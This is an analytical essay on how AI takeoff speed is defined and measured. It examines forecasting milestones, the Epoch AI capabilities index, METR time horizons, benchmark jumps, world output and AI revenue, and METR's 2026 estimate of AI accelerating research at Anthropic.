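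The rate of progress matters for questions such as whether the first country to build AGI could impose its will on the others. A six-month lead would amount to two centuries of weapons technology at 400 years of progress a year, but only one year's worth at two years of progress a year. Two people who agree that a country will get AGI six months before its rivals can therefore expect very different outcomes.

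Her measure is easier to interpret than "superintelligence", but it depends on more than AI capability. People or machines still have to build and test a new battery, so a delay in building laboratories could make takeoff look slower even if the AI were just as capable.

### One forecast, two takeoff lengths

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the "first general AI system", which must meet a higher standard. A hypothetical forecaster might expect weakly general AI in mid-2028, the first general AI system in mid-2032 and superintelligence in mid-2034.

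| Milestone she calls "AGI" | Wait for AGI, from mid-2026 | Takeoff from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 2 years | About 6 years |
| First general AI system | About 6 years | About 2 years |

A forecaster can describe the same forecast as short timelines and a slow takeoff if she counts from an early milestone, or as longer timelines and a fast takeoff if she counts from a later one. If she named the milestone each time, nobody would think she had changed her mind.

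The example treats each date as certain, but real forecasts are spread over many years. As with Greenblatt's dates, the difference between two medians can overstate the time a forecaster expects between the events. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. His medians for the Automated Coder and superintelligence were 2032 and 2036, four years apart, but his median takeoff was two years.

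Lifland's explanation is that the wait for the Automated Coder and the further wait for TED-AI both have long tails. For example, suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 3, 5 or 9 years, and TED-AI is equally likely to follow 6 months, 1 year or 6 years later, regardless of when the Automated Coder arrived. Across the nine equally likely combinations, the median arrival time is 5 years for the Automated Coder and 9 years for TED-AI. These medians are 4 years apart, yet the median gap is 1 year, because a long delay at either step can make TED-AI late but only the second step affects the gap.

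If Metaculus's medians for its two questions were four years apart, that wouldn't mean its forecasters expected four years to pass between weakly general AI and the first general AI system, partly because the two questions may attract different people. To learn how long forecasters expect the gap to be, Metaculus would have to ask them directly.

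## AI progress from 2023 to 2026 on several measures

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a milestone by extending a measured trend. Since 2023, AI has improved quickly on broad collections of tests and abruptly on some individual tests, while the growth rate of world output has hardly changed. People can therefore find evidence for a fast or slow takeoff, and for a smooth or abrupt one, depending on which measures they choose.

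### The rate of progress rose in 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty tests into one score for each model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, so the pace increased by roughly 90 percent. In a later analysis of the period from September 2024 onward, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year.

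The rate of progress increased, without a jump in level. The size of the increase depends on the measure. Epoch AI notes that METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete show an acceleration of only 40 percent, in October 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it compared. The estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, and they affect how slow the earlier period looks.

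The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had also begun to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. Progress can speed up because people find a better method, so a steeper curve alone is not evidence that AI has begun to improve itself.

### Looking for jumps in level

Reasoning models also brought a small jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, up from the previous best of 130.0, set that June. The table gives the size of the jump by AI Impacts' rule, as years of progress at the earlier rate minus the 0.23 years between the two scores, for several estimates of that rate.

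| Earlier rate, in points a year | Where the rate comes from | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Straight line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning | 0.9 years |
| 8 | Epoch AI's trend before April 2024 | 0.6 years |
| 15 | Epoch AI's trend after April 2024 | 0.2 years |

The best score in April 2026 was 162, for GPT-5.5 Pro, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 167. At the trend of 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes about 0.36 years, which is about the time between the two releases, so there was no jump above the trend.

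In November the best score rose again, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. That appears to be six months of progress in about two months, or a jump of four months, but Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scores 126 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 122 on Globaia's chart, and a revision of that size could account for more than half of the jump.

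None of these steps comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, but that threshold is now very hard to reach. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, around three times the index's rise since GPT-4. A jump equal to one year of progress would be larger than the index's rise across seven successive record-holders, from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That jump would be far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity, but developers would still care about losing the chance to study the models it skipped.

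### Why single tests leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Those scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers.

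Mathematics scores made a similar leap. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 88 percent. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 155 to 162 between December 2025 and June 2026, almost exactly on trend.

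Test scores can jump like this if a model gets no credit until it does everything right. This could happen, for example, if a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |

The first halving barely changes the score, while the last adds 25 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at completed tasks would think AI had made no progress for a long time and then suddenly improved. A broad index smooths this out because its tests differ in difficulty. Scores on some tests are still near zero while scores on others are rising quickly or have reached their maximum.

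The index is therefore a better guide to general progress, but the leaps are real and matter to anyone concerned with a particular ability. For example, the chance of completing a 50-step attack on a computer network could rise from 0.5 to 53 percent over three generations of models while the index stayed on its usual trend.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the measured growth rate depends on the trend's start date. The table uses METR's figures from January 2026. The last column shows how long AI would take to progress from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks (about a year of full-time human work).

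| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth a year | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years |

METR corrected its method two months later, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too low. Globaia gives 129 days for the trend since 2023. The shortest period best reflects current methods, but it contains the fewest models, so a couple of unusually good ones can change the result.

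Measured progress also depends on the required success rate. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes with a 50 percent success rate, a record at the time. At 80 percent, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimates horizons from a curve of success rates against task length, so it needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence about where it would start to fail.

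A few task results can greatly change the estimated horizon. Opus 4.5's estimated odds of success fall from 4 to 1 (80 percent) on 27-minute tasks to even (50 percent) on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the odds fall by the same factor each time task length doubles, that factor is about 1.5. At that rate, a model that succeeds at 50 percent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that succeeds at 60 percent has a horizon of about 32 hours. With 31 tasks of that length, the difference is about three successes, so a reported increase from 16 to 32 hours could be due to chance.

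### World output and AI revenue

World output has continued to grow by roughly 3 percent a year, with no sign of faster growth in the aggregate figures. At that rate, it rises by about 13 percent in four years, far short of the doubling that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires.

AI companies' revenue growth has sped up considerably. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company grew faster.

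In Christiano's simple model, if human output stayed constant and AI output kept growing 4.7-fold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about 37 percent as much as people. Total output would have grown by only about 37 percent over the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast by his test. Revenue is a poor measure of output, and companies may not sustain that growth for long. But world output has not yet accelerated, which is what one would expect either shortly before a fast takeoff or many years before a slow one.

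### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

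The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

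The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic started behind its rivals and caught up. Epoch AI's public scores give this some support. Anthropic's best model gained 15.5 points between September 2025 and June 2026, but about 3 of those points only closed the gap with GPT-5. But 1.4 may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the research, and AI mostly helped them rather than working on its own.

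Anthropic had reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's central estimate doesn't necessarily contradict that, because it includes speed-up from every cause. Globaia describes a calculation by the AI Futures Project in which progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain. AI alone then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast without AI having caused a twofold acceleration.

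But the margin is thin, and METR's range extends well past it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR also thought Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

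Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on average, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a small survey with poorly framed questions.

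Even an accurate figure for labour would overstate the effect on progress, since researchers also need chips for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. If the same proportional relationship held for larger gains, a 12-fold gain in labour would speed up progress about 2.7-fold, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

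Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

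### One jump, a faster pace or a feedback loop

Several paths could produce a gain of 29 points in a year. Anthropic might have made one jump of 14 points while continuing at its old pace of 15 points a year. It might have moved to a pace of 29 points a year and stayed there. Or AI might be making research steadily faster, so that the pace rose from 15 to 43 over the year and will continue to rise. The table extends each of these simplified paths by another year.

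| Path | October 2025 to October 2026 | Following year | Following year, in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in level | 29 points | 15 points | 1 |
| One change of rate | 29 points | 29 points | About 2 |
| Rate that continues to rise | 29 points | 57 points | Almost 4 |

The case for a jump starts with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model brought more than eight months of progress in two months, which would be a jump of at least six months, but stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that released models alone could be used to argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving quickly afterwards.

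That is a good argument against a single jump, but it doesn't show whether the pace is now faster but steady, or still rising. A year of noisy scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell. Writers at Scheme, whom Globaia cites, think even a one-off jump from a larger training run still fits the data. If that is what happened, they put the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5 and expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

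METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would clearly stop progress over the next twelve months. It therefore considered further acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in its final view. Another year of scores would be more informative, since the three paths in the table soon diverge.

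### Whether takeoff has begun

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubted that an explosion was under way and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. These claims concern different measures. AI could help researchers work faster without getting much better at completing whole research tasks alone, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic.

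The answer also depends on which milestone starts the clock.

| Takeoff starts when | What would show it | The record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Faster progress that people can attribute to AI | Probably true at Anthropic |
| AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | Tests of AI on tasks from across the economy | No direct measurement |
| AI does all AI research and development (Forethought) | Research that continues without people | Not reached |
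| World output begins its first four-year doubling (Christiano) | Growth of about 19 percent a year | No sign |

Davidson expected that when AI could automate 20 percent of tasks, it would make AI research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic falls in that range, so takeoff as he defines it may have started or be close. This is only suggestive, because AI companies may be much better than other businesses at using AI, and nobody has checked whether the same models could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

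Forethought's starting point is clearly further off. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and found that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level request, and a person approved the result. Globaia notes that no part of the work was fully automated. The share Claude leads could keep rising quickly for some time before people become unnecessary, especially if choosing what to work on is the last thing AI learns to do well.

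### Measuring progress beyond human level

All of these measures become less useful as AI overtakes people. METR's horizons depend on how long a person needs for a task, which has no clear meaning if no person could complete it. FrontierMath can't distinguish two models that solve every problem. New tests can extend the scale for a while, but people have to be able to write them and check the answers. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

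The record also doesn't show how far superintelligence is from AGI, because Epoch AI's index has no agreed score for either. If superintelligence were 40 points above AGI, closing the gap would take almost three years at 14 points a year and less than a year and a half at twice that pace. If it were 140 points above, even the faster pace would take five years. The scores since 2023 give some evidence about the pace, but only for systems that still rely on human researchers.
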